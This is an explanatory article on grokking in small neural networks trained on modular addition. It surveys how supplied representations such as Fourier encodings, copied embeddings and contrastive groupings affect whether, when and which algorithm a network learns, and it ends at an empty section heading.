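# Can supplying the right representation steer which algorithm a model learns?

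## Representations, algorithms and how one can influence the other

A neural network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. During training, a procedure called an optimiser repeatedly compares the network's outputs on a set of examples with the correct answers and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. Researchers choose the data, the layout of the network and the training procedure, but they don't write the steps that the trained network follows. Those steps result from the combination of these choices.

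A finite set of examples never determines what those steps will be. The standard test case is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13, because 110 exceeds 97 by 13. The numbers 0 to 96 make 9,409 ordered pairs. Suppose a researcher trains a network on a fifth of them and keeps the rest for testing. The network could answer every training pair correctly by storing the answers, by adding, or by adding only on those pairs and outputting 5 for everything else. The first and third methods would fail on the test pairs, but test results cannot distinguish between two methods that answer every pair correctly.

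Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) formalised the puzzle in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* by considering all the networks of one design that fit the observed pairs with the smallest possible weights. These networks may differ on unseen pairs. For addition modulo p, even the worst of them gets almost every unseen pair right as p grows. For a table filled in at random, under the rule that each symbol appears once in every row and column, no learning method that sees only part of the table can be expected to fill in the rest. The team also shuffled the names of the numbers in the addition table for p = 97, so that the table looked as disorderly as a random one when written as a formula. The shuffling preserves the structure of addition, and training can recover it. All 30 training runs on shuffled addition generalised, with a median accuracy of 100 per cent, while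 24 runs on random tables ended below 0.14 per cent on unseen entries.

Researchers can also try to supply some of that structure in advance by encoding the inputs in a suitable way, and then check what the network does with it. This matters for AI safety because different computations can produce the same behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for examining the internals of neural networks, that developers need to know how a model produces a behaviour when a safety guarantee must hold beyond the inputs they tested.

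### Terms

A representation is the way a network encodes information as numbers, either in its input or in its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes. An embedding is the list of numbers (a vector) that stands for one input symbol, so a network for addition modulo 97 has one embedding for each number from 0 to 96. An algorithm is the series of steps the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. A circuit is the set of neurons and weights that carries out the algorithm in a given network. A generalising solution is a learned computation that is also correct on inputs absent from the training data.

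An algorithm should be distinguished from the circuit that implements it, because a change in training can alter the circuit considerably while the algorithm stays the same. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) shows this in networks trained on addition modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Under a standard training procedure, the network used the equivalent of about 154 neurons. Rescaling the learning signal so that every neuron received the same amount raised that figure to about 254. Both networks carried out the same computation with sines and cosines.

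### Two ways to write down a number

The simplest encoding is one-hot, which turns each number into a list of 97 entries, all zero except for a 1 in the number's own place. Any two one-hot lists are equally far apart, so nothing in the encoding indicates that 13 is next to 14 or that 96 is followed by 0. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, which is equivalent. The paper points out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding numbers modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed, so a network that receives only the symbols cannot tell the two tasks apart. Most networks convert the one-hot list into a shorter embedding in their first layer. These embeddings start out random, so any order they later show comes from training.

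Fourier features build the order in from the start. They place the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn and k is a whole number called the frequency, and they record the position as two values:

cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p)

With k = 1 and p = 97, the numbers are spaced around the circle like the hours on a 97-hour clock, about 3.7 degrees apart. The number 60 is at 222.7 degrees and 50 is at 185.6 degrees. The two angles add up to 408.2 degrees (allowing for rounding), and subtracting a full turn of 360 degrees leaves 48.2, which is the angle of 13. Addition becomes rotation, with no separate step for taking the remainder, because a full turn leads back to the same point on the circle.

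Frequency k winds the numbers around the circle k times, so a higher frequency spreads neighbouring numbers further apart. Since 97 is prime, no two numbers land on the same spot for any k from 1 to 96. Networks that learn this kind of solution generally use several frequencies together, because a single frequency can barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 1, for example, 13 and 14 are less than four degrees apart. If the correct answer is 13, a network that scores each candidate by the cosine of its angular distance from the correct answer would give 13 a score of 1 and 14 a score of 0.998. Adding scores from several frequencies widens this gap, because they all peak at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

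*Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, uses ordinary addition to show why such an arrangement helps with pairs the network never saw. Their network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a straight line, those of 5 and 9 have exactly the same sum as those of 6 and 8. A decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 from the training data then receives the same vector for 5 + 9 and answers correctly, even though that pair is new. With random embeddings the two sums would differ, and the training example would help little with 5 + 9.

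*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) stresses that training will not necessarily find Fourier features, even if the network can use them. Which features it finds seems to depend partly on the initial weights. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed a network with one hidden layer and found that frequencies compete within each neuron. A frequency tends to win if it is already strong in the random initial weights and its input and output phases (the offsets of its waves) are nearly aligned at the start. This suggests that researchers could influence which frequency wins by setting the initial weights.

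### Grokking

On small tasks of this kind, networks often fit the training data long before they begin to generalise to unseen inputs. This delay is called grokking, after the 2022 paper by Power and colleagues that first reported it.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, give a typical training curve for addition modulo 97. They trained a network on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs. By step 1,000 it answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs was only about 20 per cent. Even that probably overstates how well it had generalised, because about a fifth of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse order. The network adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, so 60 + 50 and 50 + 60 are the same input. Test accuracy stayed low for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99 per cent at step 33,000.

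The length of the delay depends heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network with five different seeds. Four runs generalised, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth had not generalised when training stopped at 400,000 steps. Comparing one run with an intervention to one run without it therefore provides very little evidence of the intervention's effect.

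Weight decay plays a large part in most accounts of the delay. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so weights stay large only if they keep reducing the error. Memorising answers takes more total weight than learning a compact rule, so once both fit the training data, weight decay gradually removes the memorised answers. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed on one of their tasks, compared with most other interventions. It is not strictly necessary, though. Their best-known curve comes from a run without it, in which a network trained on division modulo 97 fitted the training data in under 1,000 steps and generalised after nearly a million. Manir and Rupa report that in some settings, strong decay kept the network from fitting even the training data.

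Liu, Kitouni and colleagues showed in 2022 that generalisation coincides with the network's embeddings becoming ordered, which for modular addition means forming a circle. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on addition modulo 113 and worked out the whole computation it had learned. The computation relied on five frequencies. Removing these from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

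They also tracked the computation through training, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data. The model memorised the training examples in the first 1,400 epochs. The Fourier circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only in the next few thousand epochs, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

### Ways to supply a representation

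Researchers have several means of putting a representation into a network, or of keeping one out:

- They can fix the input encoding, for instance by feeding the network Fourier features in place of one-hot lists.
- They can choose the initial embeddings and let training adjust them. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, train a small, weak network first and use its embeddings to start off a larger one.
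- They can add an auxiliary loss, a second training objective alongside the task. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, used one that rewards a network for representing chosen groups of inputs as alike, such as all pairs with the same sum.
- They can change the tokenizer, the rule that cuts text or numbers into symbols, so that 1234 arrives as four digits or as one unit. They can also label positions, so that the network receives the information that two digits are both tens.
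- They can train the network on another task first, in the hope that it carries over what it learned there.
- They can remove a concept during training, by suppressing the activations that encode it, so that the network has to learn the task without it.

These methods differ in how long their influence lasts. An input encoding or a tokenizer stays in place throughout training. Initial embeddings and earlier tasks set only the starting point, which later updates can overwrite. An auxiliary loss acts for as long as it is switched on, but it also competes with the main task and may disturb training in ways unrelated to its content. None of these methods determines what the later layers do, so a network given perfect Fourier features can still memorise.

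### Whether, when and which

Supplying a representation can change three separate things: whether the network generalises, when it does so, and which algorithm it learns. Accuracy on unseen inputs at the end of training measures whether it generalises, and the number of steps needed to reach a set accuracy measures when.

Whether a network generalises and how quickly it does so can be hard to separate in practice, because every experiment ends after a limited number of steps. Manir and Rupa's slow run, with its delay of 210,000 steps, would have counted as a failure under a limit of 100,000. But the two outcomes don't always go together. In Howe's experiments, 14 of 15 networks generalised with an auxiliary loss that grouped pairs by their difference, the wrong grouping for addition, but the typical run was no faster.

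Two different algorithms may both score 100 per cent on a task, so researchers have to examine a network's internals to find out which one it uses. This is true even of modular addition, for which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two distinct procedures that very similar networks learn. Both procedures place the numbers on circles, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents them as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of description, which any claim that an intervention changed the algorithm should specify.

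Speed is the easiest effect to measure and also to overinterpret. Howe also ran an experiment that supplied no information about addition and only limited the overall size of the weights during training. Networks generalised a median of 8.6 times faster than the baseline. This fits the earlier finding of Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), whose paper *Omnigrok* traced the delay in generalisation to the size of the weights and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. Such a speed-up may mean only that the network reached the usual solution sooner.

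If the generalising circuit is largely complete before test accuracy jumps, as the timeline of Nanda and colleagues suggests, anything that clears away the memorised answers more quickly will bring the jump forward without altering the circuit's algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) offers more direct evidence that a network can contain the solution before test accuracy rises. Idealised networks built from the wave phases of networks that scored 0.40 per cent reached 95.8 per cent accuracy. Conversely, an intervention could replace one algorithm with another that takes just as long to learn, and a researcher who looked only at the training curves would wrongly conclude that it had done nothing.

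## Modular addition with ready-made number encodings

The most direct way to supply a representation is to encode the inputs in it. Xu and colleagues did this for addition modulo 113. They trained a feed-forward network (plain layers of neurons, without a transformer's attention mechanism) on a random quarter of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, repeating the training for each of four encodings.

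### Four encodings of the same numbers

The first encoding was one-hot. The second used binary digits, which reflect the size of a number (13 becomes 0001101). The third was a Fourier encoding, for which the team chose seven frequencies, the primes from 2 to 17, turning each number into 14 sine and cosine values. The fourth came from text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model that converts text into vectors.

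| Encoding | Values per number | Best learning rate | Best weight decay | Delay before generalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 113 | 0.01 | 5 | Yes |
| Binary | 7 | 0.01 | 1 | No |
| Fourier | 14 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No |
| GPT text embedding | 128 | 0.01 | 1 | Yes |

With one-hot lists and GPT embeddings, the network memorised the training pairs first and generalised later in a sharp jump. With binary digits, accuracy on unseen pairs rose steadily. With Fourier features, the network reached perfect accuracy on the training and unseen pairs at the same time.

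The team tuned the training settings separately for each encoding and kept the combination that first reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs. The one-hot delay is more convincing because this search included the initial size of the weights, which *Omnigrok* had identified as the cause of the delay. But separate tuning also meant that the runs differed in more than their encodings. The Fourier network's learning rate was ten times higher than the others', which may explain some of its lead.

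Part of the one-hot delay may also come from having to train an embedding. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) compared feed-forward networks that receive the two numbers as plain values, such as 60 and 50, with networks that look up a trainable embedding for each number. On modular addition, the networks with plain values generalised straight away, while those with embeddings did so after a delay. The paper attributes the delay to the fact that an embedding receives a useful update only when its number appears in the current batch of examples, and that the next layer multiplies it by weights that are also changing. Giving the embeddings a higher learning rate sped up generalisation. This explanation applies to one-hot inputs, where the first layer acts as a trainable embedding table, but not to the GPT result, where the delay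 occurred even though the vectors stayed fixed during training.

An encoding that helps with one task may be useless for another. Binary digits removed the sharp jump on modular addition but not on modular multiplication. AlquBoj and colleagues also found that their networks with plain values failed to generalise on multiplication. Yet multiplying non-zero numbers is just addition with the symbols renamed, so some ordering of the numbers must help.

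A useful circle for multiplication modulo 7 would list the numbers in the order of the powers of a suitable number, such as 3. Starting with 3^0, these powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 modulo 7. Binary digits instead arrange the numbers by size. With the powers of 3, one can multiply two numbers by adding their exponents. For example, 2 is 3^2 and 6 is 3^3, so their product is 3^5, which is 5. This is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

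In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found the same hidden order in kernel machines, which are not neural networks. Kernel machines predict by comparing inputs with training examples and cannot learn features of their own. The researchers added a procedure that repeatedly adjusts how the machine weighs its inputs. When they trained it on modular addition, the table of adjustments developed a striped, circulant pattern, in which each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place. For multiplication, the stripes appeared only when the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent.

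They then transformed the inputs with circulant tables of random values. Standard kernel machines learned modular arithmetic easily from these inputs, and neural networks needed far less training than usual. Nobody had picked good frequencies for the tables, but moving to the next number always shifts the encoding by one place, wrapping around at the end. The cyclic order thus seems to matter more than the particular sines and cosines that express it.

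### Copying an embedding from a weaker network

For most tasks, nobody knows a suitable encoding in advance. GrokTransfer, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, obtains one from the training data:

1. Train a small, weak network with its own embedding table until it reaches some accuracy on held-out pairs. For modular addition, this network had embeddings of four values and a hidden layer of 16 neurons.
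2. Copy its embedding table, A, which has 113 rows of four values.
3. Fill a matrix B, with four rows and 128 columns, with random values, and use the product A·B as the embedding table of the larger target network. Every number then starts with an embedding of 128 values, computed from its four copied ones.
4. Train the target network on the same data, letting both A and B change.

Because B converts between sizes, the two networks can have different widths or designs. Training can overwrite the copied values, but the target's embeddings keep their product form, which confines them to four dimensions.

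This restriction is unlikely to help by itself, even though it leaves less room for memorising. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on modular addition from one-hot inputs, but forced the data through a narrow bottleneck layer. When that layer had four or eight dimensions, the network memorised the training pairs and did not generalise within 50,000 steps. This is only a rough control, because their network and training set differed from those of Xu and colleagues.

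GrokTransfer nearly eliminated the delay on both addition and multiplication. Its success on multiplication, where binary digits had failed, makes sense because the weak network learns its table from examples of the task, so it can learn whatever order the task requires.

A weak network can pass on a good representation even if its own answers are poor. Xu and colleagues proved this for XOR, a simpler task. In their experiment, each input had 80,000 entries. The first two were each 1 or −1, the label was their product, and the rest were small noise. Trained on 400 examples, a network with 2,048 neurons fitted the training data by the fifth pass and generalised around the 80th.

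A network with three neurons cannot exceed 75 per cent accuracy on this task. The two relevant entries have four possible combinations of signs, and a perfect solution needs a neuron for each, but the trained network covers only three. Its weights still identify the two relevant entries among the 80,000. Used as an embedding, they reduce every input to three values, and the four combinations form well-separated clusters. A wide network that receives these values can recover the missing combination, because that combination is the mirror image of one the weights cover. The proof shows that, with high probability, the wide network classifies all the training examples and nearly all new ones correctly after a single gradient step.

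The first network can be too weak. If it has only one neuron, it reduces each input to a single value, and both labels occur on each side of zero, so the target cannot separate them however much it trains.

For modular addition, the team tested how well the weak network has to perform. They copied its embedding table at eight points between epochs 100 and 2,000 and trained a target network from each copy for 10,000 epochs. The better the weak network was when copied, the better the target became. The target came close to perfect accuracy with little delay only if the weak network had already begun to generalise. GrokTransfer therefore shifts the delay to the weak network, which takes little compute to train.

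The weak network does not have to finish training, though. In the transformer experiments described below, the team copied the table when the weak network first reached 30 per cent accuracy. This fits the finding of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* that a network can contain useful wave phases before it generalises. Unlike the idealised networks in that study, a copied table also includes the noise, which may be why the earliest copies helped less.

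One of these experiments used an eight-layer transformer as the target. Training the weak network took 2.8 seconds and training the transformer from its table took 71.1 seconds, together about a fifth of the 392.7 seconds needed to train the same transformer from scratch. On a two-layer transformer, Xu and colleagues compared their method with Grokfast, which speeds up generalisation by amplifying part of the learning signal. The gap between reaching 95 per cent accuracy on the training pairs and reaching it on the test pairs was 46 epochs with GrokTransfer and 1,119 with Grokfast. Both comparisons give only one figure per method, with no spread over random seeds, which matters because the delay varied widely between seeds in Manir and Rupa's runs.

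All these results concern accuracy, delay and computation. Xu and colleagues did not work out which algorithm the target networks used for modular addition. A transformer can combine two numbers in ways that a small feed-forward network cannot, so a transformer that starts with the weak network's embeddings may learn a different algorithm.

*Beyond Embedding Transfer* (Jia, 2026) tested which parts of a trained network help a new network learn a related task when copied into it. Jia copied weights from a one-layer transformer that had learned a + b modulo 113 into networks that had to learn 2a + b, rescaling the copied weights to the size of fresh ones. Each condition was run with twelve seeds. When only the input embeddings were copied, all twelve networks reached 90 per cent accuracy on held-out pairs, after 4,221 steps on average. Within 30,000 steps, none reached that accuracy when only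 the inner layers were copied, and only two did with no copied weights.

Adding the inner layers to the copied embeddings cut the average to 1,354 steps. The inner layers helped only when the input or output table was copied too, presumably because they had adapted to the donor's representation. When Jia copied the embeddings without rescaling them, recipients needed 18,033 steps on average, so a good representation can lose much of its benefit if its weights have the wrong scale.

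### A network whose encoding limits what it can learn

In most networks it is hard to distinguish what an encoding makes possible from what it only makes easier. Kam and colleagues studied a network simple enough to answer this mathematically. It receives each number a as ω^a, a point on a circle at the angle 2πa/p. This is the Fourier encoding at frequency 1, written as one complex number instead of a cosine and a sine. Multiplying two such points adds their angles, so ω^a · ω^b = ω^(a+b).

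Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the two inputs and raises it to a fixed power k (a letter that now stands for the power and no longer for a frequency). The output is a weighted sum of the neurons, and the network has to produce ω raised to the correct answer. For k = 2, a neuron with weights w and u computes:

(wω^a + uω^b)^2 = w^2 · ω^(2a) + 2wu · ω^(a+b) + u^2 · ω^(2b)

The middle term encodes a + b. Two neurons are enough to isolate it, because (x + y)^2 − (x − y)^2 = 4xy. But every neuron produces the same three terms with different weights, so however many neurons the network has, it can output only mixtures of ω^(2a), ω^(a+b) and ω^(2b).

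The same expansion for any power k yields the terms ω^(la + (k−l)b), where l runs from 0 to k, so the multipliers of a and b always add up to k. To learn the task ma + nb, the network has to output ω^(ma+nb). If m + n = k, this is one of the available terms, and a network with at least k + 1 neurons can isolate it. If m + n differs from k, the required term is missing, and no combination of the others can reproduce it, because waves with different multipliers are orthogonal over the full set of pairs (a, b).

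The rule holds for non-negative multipliers when k and m + n are smaller than p. Subtraction modulo 97 is equivalent to a + 96b, so it would require k = 97. With k = 3, the network can learn 2a + b but not a + b, although the encoding suits modular addition perfectly. Kam and colleagues prove that the training error on a + b stays above a fixed level at any width, so the network cannot memorise the answers either.

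They tested the rule in 585 runs, covering 39 tasks modulo 97, five powers (k = 2 to 6) and three seeds for each combination. The rule predicted the outcome of 584 runs. All 510 runs that should have failed did so, and 74 of the 75 that should have succeeded learned the task almost at once, with no delay between training and test accuracy. The exception was a run on a + 5b with k = 6, a task the network learned at all three seeds with longer training. An ordinary network with one-hot inputs memorised all 39 tasks, which confirms that the failures came from the special network, not the tasks.

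The team then replaced the fixed circle with trainable embeddings that started either at random angles or at the Fourier values. Both versions learned 38 of the 39 tasks at every power, failing only on a × b, and took similar numbers of steps.

The embeddings removed the restriction m + n = k by taking over part of the calculation. With k = 3, for example, one of the available terms is the embedding of a times the square of the embedding of b. This term can produce a + b if training sets the embedding of b to ω^(49b), because squaring that gives ω^(98b), which equals ω^b since 98 leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 97. For a² + b², the embedding table can store the squares as angles. No table works for a × b, because its answers do not split into a small number of products of one part that depends on a and another that depends on b.

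Kam and colleagues conclude that success depended on what the network could represent, and that starting close to the Fourier values made little difference. This is compatible with the benefit of GrokTransfer. With the Fourier values fixed, only 25 of the 195 combinations of task and power were learnable, so in the other 170, training had to move the embeddings away from those values. GrokTransfer instead starts from embeddings that another network has already fitted to the same task.

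The experiment also distinguishes preparing the numbers from combining them. An embedding table processes each number separately, so it cannot combine them. The neurons do that by raising their sums to a power, a step that training cannot change. How much that step must compute depends on the task and on how the table has already transformed the numbers.

### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze more than 25 million random weights in the layers between the input and output of a two-layer transformer. They trained only the embeddings at the input and the matching table at the output. On addition modulo 199, the median accuracy on unseen pairs was 100 per cent over ten random starts.

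Zhong and Andreas trained on 95 per cent of all pairs, which makes their test easier than the one Xu and colleagues used. Most of the unseen pairs also appeared in training in reverse order. But memorising alone did not produce the result. When they trained only the input embeddings and left the output table random, the network answered 68.3 per cent of the training pairs correctly and only 1.2 per cent of the unseen ones. Training only the output table gave 47.9 and 0.4 per cent. The network generalised only when they trained both the input embeddings and the output table to fit the frozen layers.

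The learned embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks. Zhong and Andreas argue that the random layers already contain the necessary computation, and that training finds an encoding that confines the activity to a small set of directions in which the layers happen to perform it. As evidence, they report that ten directions accounted for 72.9 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 42.0 per cent in a fully trained network.

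With a width of 16 instead of 1,024, the random transformer got 1.3 per cent of the unseen pairs right, while a fully trained network of the same size got 97.2 per cent. A narrow random network offers far fewer possible computations to choose from than a very wide one. Zhong and Andreas also tested how well networks of width 128 could memorise a table of arbitrary answers. The fully trained network stored about 80 per cent of the table and the random one less than 5 per cent. Trainable embeddings therefore cannot make a frozen network compute just anything, and success on modular addition depends on operations that the random layers can supply.

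The algorithm exists only in the trained embeddings and the frozen layers together. The embeddings don't combine the two numbers, and before training, nothing in the frozen layers specified which vector stood for which number. The same frozen layers handled other tasks, such as adding ten-digit numbers and checking brackets, when Zhong and Andreas trained different embeddings for them.

It is less clear which algorithm the combination carries out. Zhong and Andreas used two measures from *The Clock and the Pizza* to distinguish the two algorithms that paper describes. The Clock multiplies values from the two embeddings to add their angles, while the Pizza works from the average of the embeddings. Gradient symmetricity measures whether small changes to either embedding affect the output in the same way. Distance irrelevance measures how little the network's score for the correct answer depends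 on the difference between the two numbers.

The random transformer scored 0.88 on both gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, which Zhong and Andreas consider consistent with a Clock-like solution. In the original experiments, however, a typical Clock network scored 0.33 on gradient symmetricity and 0.85 on distance irrelevance, while a typical Pizza network scored 0.99 and 0.17. The random transformer is therefore closer to the Clock in distance irrelevance and to the Pizza in gradient symmetricity, and *The Clock and the Pizza* treats high gradient symmetricity as evidence against the Clock. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) questions both measures, arguing that they only detect whether neurons respond to the two inputs with different phases.

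## Injecting correct, wrong and random structure into modular addition

Xu and colleagues compared encodings that carry more or less useful order, but none that deliberately contradicts the task. Their results leave open whether the content of a representation matters or whether any strong intervention on the network's internals would help. Answering this requires structure that is just as strong but wrong. In two papers published in July 2026, with 283 training runs in total, Howe supplied correct, wrong and random structure to the same kind of small transformer in the same way.

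### A loss that groups examples

Howe used the supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues introduced for image classification in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020). The researcher first sorts the training examples into groups. The loss is low when the network represents members of the same group by vectors that point in similar directions, and members of different groups by vectors that point in different ones. For one example i, the loss is:

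L(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ_p log[ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_a exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

Here z_i is the network's vector for example i, scaled to length 1. The product z_i · z_p is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. P(i) is the set of other examples in i's group, and |P(i)| is its size. The sum over p covers P(i), and the sum over a covers every example in the batch except i. The fraction is the share of i's total similarity that falls on p, and the loss is small when most of that similarity falls on group members. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. At Howe's setting of 0.1, raising z_i · z_p by 0.1 multiplies its exponential by about 2.7.

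Khosla and colleagues trained the representation first and a classifier on top of it afterwards. Howe instead trained on both objectives at once:

total loss = task loss + λ · contrastive loss

The strength λ was 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The task was addition modulo 97, and the network was a one-layer transformer that saw 30 per cent of all pairs. The contrastive loss acted on a projection of the network's internal representation, which has 128 values, down to 64 values. Everything stayed the same between conditions except the grouping. For the pair (60, 50), the groupings work as follows:

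- **Same sum:** (60, 50) belongs with (5, 8) and (13, 0), because all three give 13.
- **Same difference:** (60, 50) belongs with (10, 0) and (5, 92), because all three give 10 when the second number is subtracted from the first.
- **Same magnitude band:** pairs belong together if they fall in the same range of size.
- **Commuted pairs:** (60, 50) belongs only with (50, 60).
- **Random:** chance decides which pairs belong together, in groups as large as those for the sum.

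Pairs with the same sum have the same correct answer, so the sum grouping follows from the training labels and adds no information to them. The contrastive loss only constrains how the network encodes those pairs internally.

### Which groupings allow generalisation

Howe counted a run as generalising if its accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95 per cent at three checks in a row within 50,000 epochs.

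| Pairs grouped together | Runs that generalised | Median speed-up over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10 of 10 | – |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 1.25 times (at λ = 1) |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | None |
| Same magnitude band | 1 of 15 | – |
| Commuted pairs | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times |
| Random | 0 of 20 | – |

The random grouping failed at every strength. One possible reason is that a network can satisfy a random grouping only by memorising where each pair belongs, which might interfere with learning the task. The magnitude bands test this explanation because they follow a simple rule that a network can learn. They blocked generalisation almost as completely, with 1 of 15 generalising compared with 0 of 20 for the random grouping, a difference well within chance. The difference grouping is also wrong for addition, but it did almost no harm.

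Howe concludes that a grouping doesn't have to match the correct labels. It has to be one that the network can express with the same features as the generalising solution. Trigonometry shows why the difference qualifies. If θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on a circle, then:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a · cos θ_b − sin θ_a · sin θ_b

cos(θ_a − θ_b) = cos θ_a · cos θ_b + sin θ_a · sin θ_b

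Both lines contain the same two products, with a different sign between them, so a network that learns to encode differences in this way has already learned most of what it needs for sums. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) provides evidence in the other direction, from sums to differences. Its experiments fitted a linear probe to predict a − b from the activations of frozen networks trained on addition modulo 113. The probe did better on networks that had generalised on addition than on those that had not.

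Magnitude bands fit the circle badly because 0 and 96 are neighbours on it but lie at opposite ends of the size range. Howe argues that periodic features cannot express such bands, but this is true only of a small set of features. With enough frequencies, waves can reproduce any pattern over 97 numbers, though a band with sharp edges needs many, and the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five. Compatibility is therefore probably a matter of degree. The bands are also the only learnable grouping Howe tested that is not built from the circle's features, so the general rule rests on one example of that kind.

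An independent experiment on a different task found a similar contrast between right and random structure. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained networks to predict the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects in sequence. There are 120 such rearrangements, so each one-hot input has 120 entries. They used the table of correct answers to calculate in advance a set of 16 directions in this space that respects the task's symmetries and still distinguishes all 120 rearrangements. On modular addition, the same calculation yields the sine and cosine of a Fourier frequency.

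When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings and output weights to these directions, networks generalised after a median of 150 steps, compared with 64,050 without intervention. Networks confined to 16 random directions reached only 14 per cent accuracy on the training data. Confinement is a harsher intervention than Howe's, because the network cannot use anything outside the chosen directions, whereas a contrastive loss only penalises some representations.

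Their experiments also show that a supplied feature can be part of the task's structure and still contain too little information to solve the task on its own. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and the parity of the result follows from the parities of the two inputs. A network that receives only parity can work out whether the answer is even or odd, but then has to guess among the 60 rearrangements with that parity. Its average accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 in 60, and the trained networks settled at about that level.

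### Weight size as a rival explanation

Eight of the 30 runs with the correct grouping, by sum, failed to generalise, while all ten baseline runs succeeded. With so few baseline runs, the gap may be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17), but the sum grouping didn't make generalisation more reliable. The failed runs were still improving slowly when training ended, and one had reached 28 per cent.

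Howe traces the stalls to a side effect of the contrastive loss. The loss depends only on the directions of the vectors, but training on it made the network's weights grow. The weight norm, which measures the weights' overall size as the square root of the sum of their squares, was typically about 121 in the sum-grouped runs at λ = 1, while baseline networks settled near 45 after generalising.

Large weights are known to delay generalisation. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 59 and rescaled the weights after every update to keep their norm constant. The median time to generalise was 4,077 steps at the norm where networks generalise without rescaling, 13,426 steps at a norm 15 per cent higher, and 27,925 steps at a norm 30 per cent higher. In a transformer without normalisation layers, the type that Howe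 used, raising the norm by 15 per cent lengthened the time from 6,608 to 73,966 steps.

The sum grouping therefore seems to help the network form useful structure but also to enlarge the weights, which slows generalisation. In Howe's account, if the groups separate before the weights have grown too much, the network generalises earlier, by a factor of up to 2.75. Otherwise it gets stuck in the slow regime.

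To test whether the groupings worked by changing the size of the weights, Howe trained 15 networks on the task alone, without grouping, but rescaled their weights at every epoch to the norm recorded in a sum-grouped run with the same random seed. None of them generalised, so the change in weight size alone cannot explain why the sum-grouped networks did.

The control doesn't show that large weights make generalisation impossible. Truong and colleagues found that no network held at 30 per cent above the usual norm generalised within 20,000 steps, but most did by 30,000. Howe's norm-matched networks had weight norms more than twice the usual level, so 50,000 epochs may have been too few for them to generalise.

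The norm-matched networks differed from the sum-grouped ones in a second way. In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026), Truong attributes most of the delay to the logits, the raw scores a network gives each possible answer. Larger weights produce larger logits. Once the correct answer's score is far above the others on every training example, the network is almost certain of its answers, the error is close to zero and the learning signal fades. Truong kept the weight norm high but divided the logits by a constant to restore their normal size. This removed 83 per cent of the added delay modulo 59 and 89 per cent modulo 97.

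Rounding can make the problem worse. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) shows that standard software, at the usual 32-bit precision, rounds part of the learning signal to zero when the correct answer leads by more than about 16.6. Correcting this made networks generalise sooner on addition modulo 31. If Howe's norm-matched runs used the standard software, rounding may have contributed to their failure.

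In those runs the logits did grow until the learning signal faded. In the runs with a contrastive loss they stayed moderate, even though the weights were just as large. The norm-matched control therefore doesn't rule out that the sum grouping helped only by restraining the logits. The random grouping rules this out, because it enlarged the weights and restrained the logits in much the same way as the sum grouping, yet none of its 20 runs generalised. That comparison is the best evidence in the two papers that the content of the grouping matters.

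### Speed without the side effect

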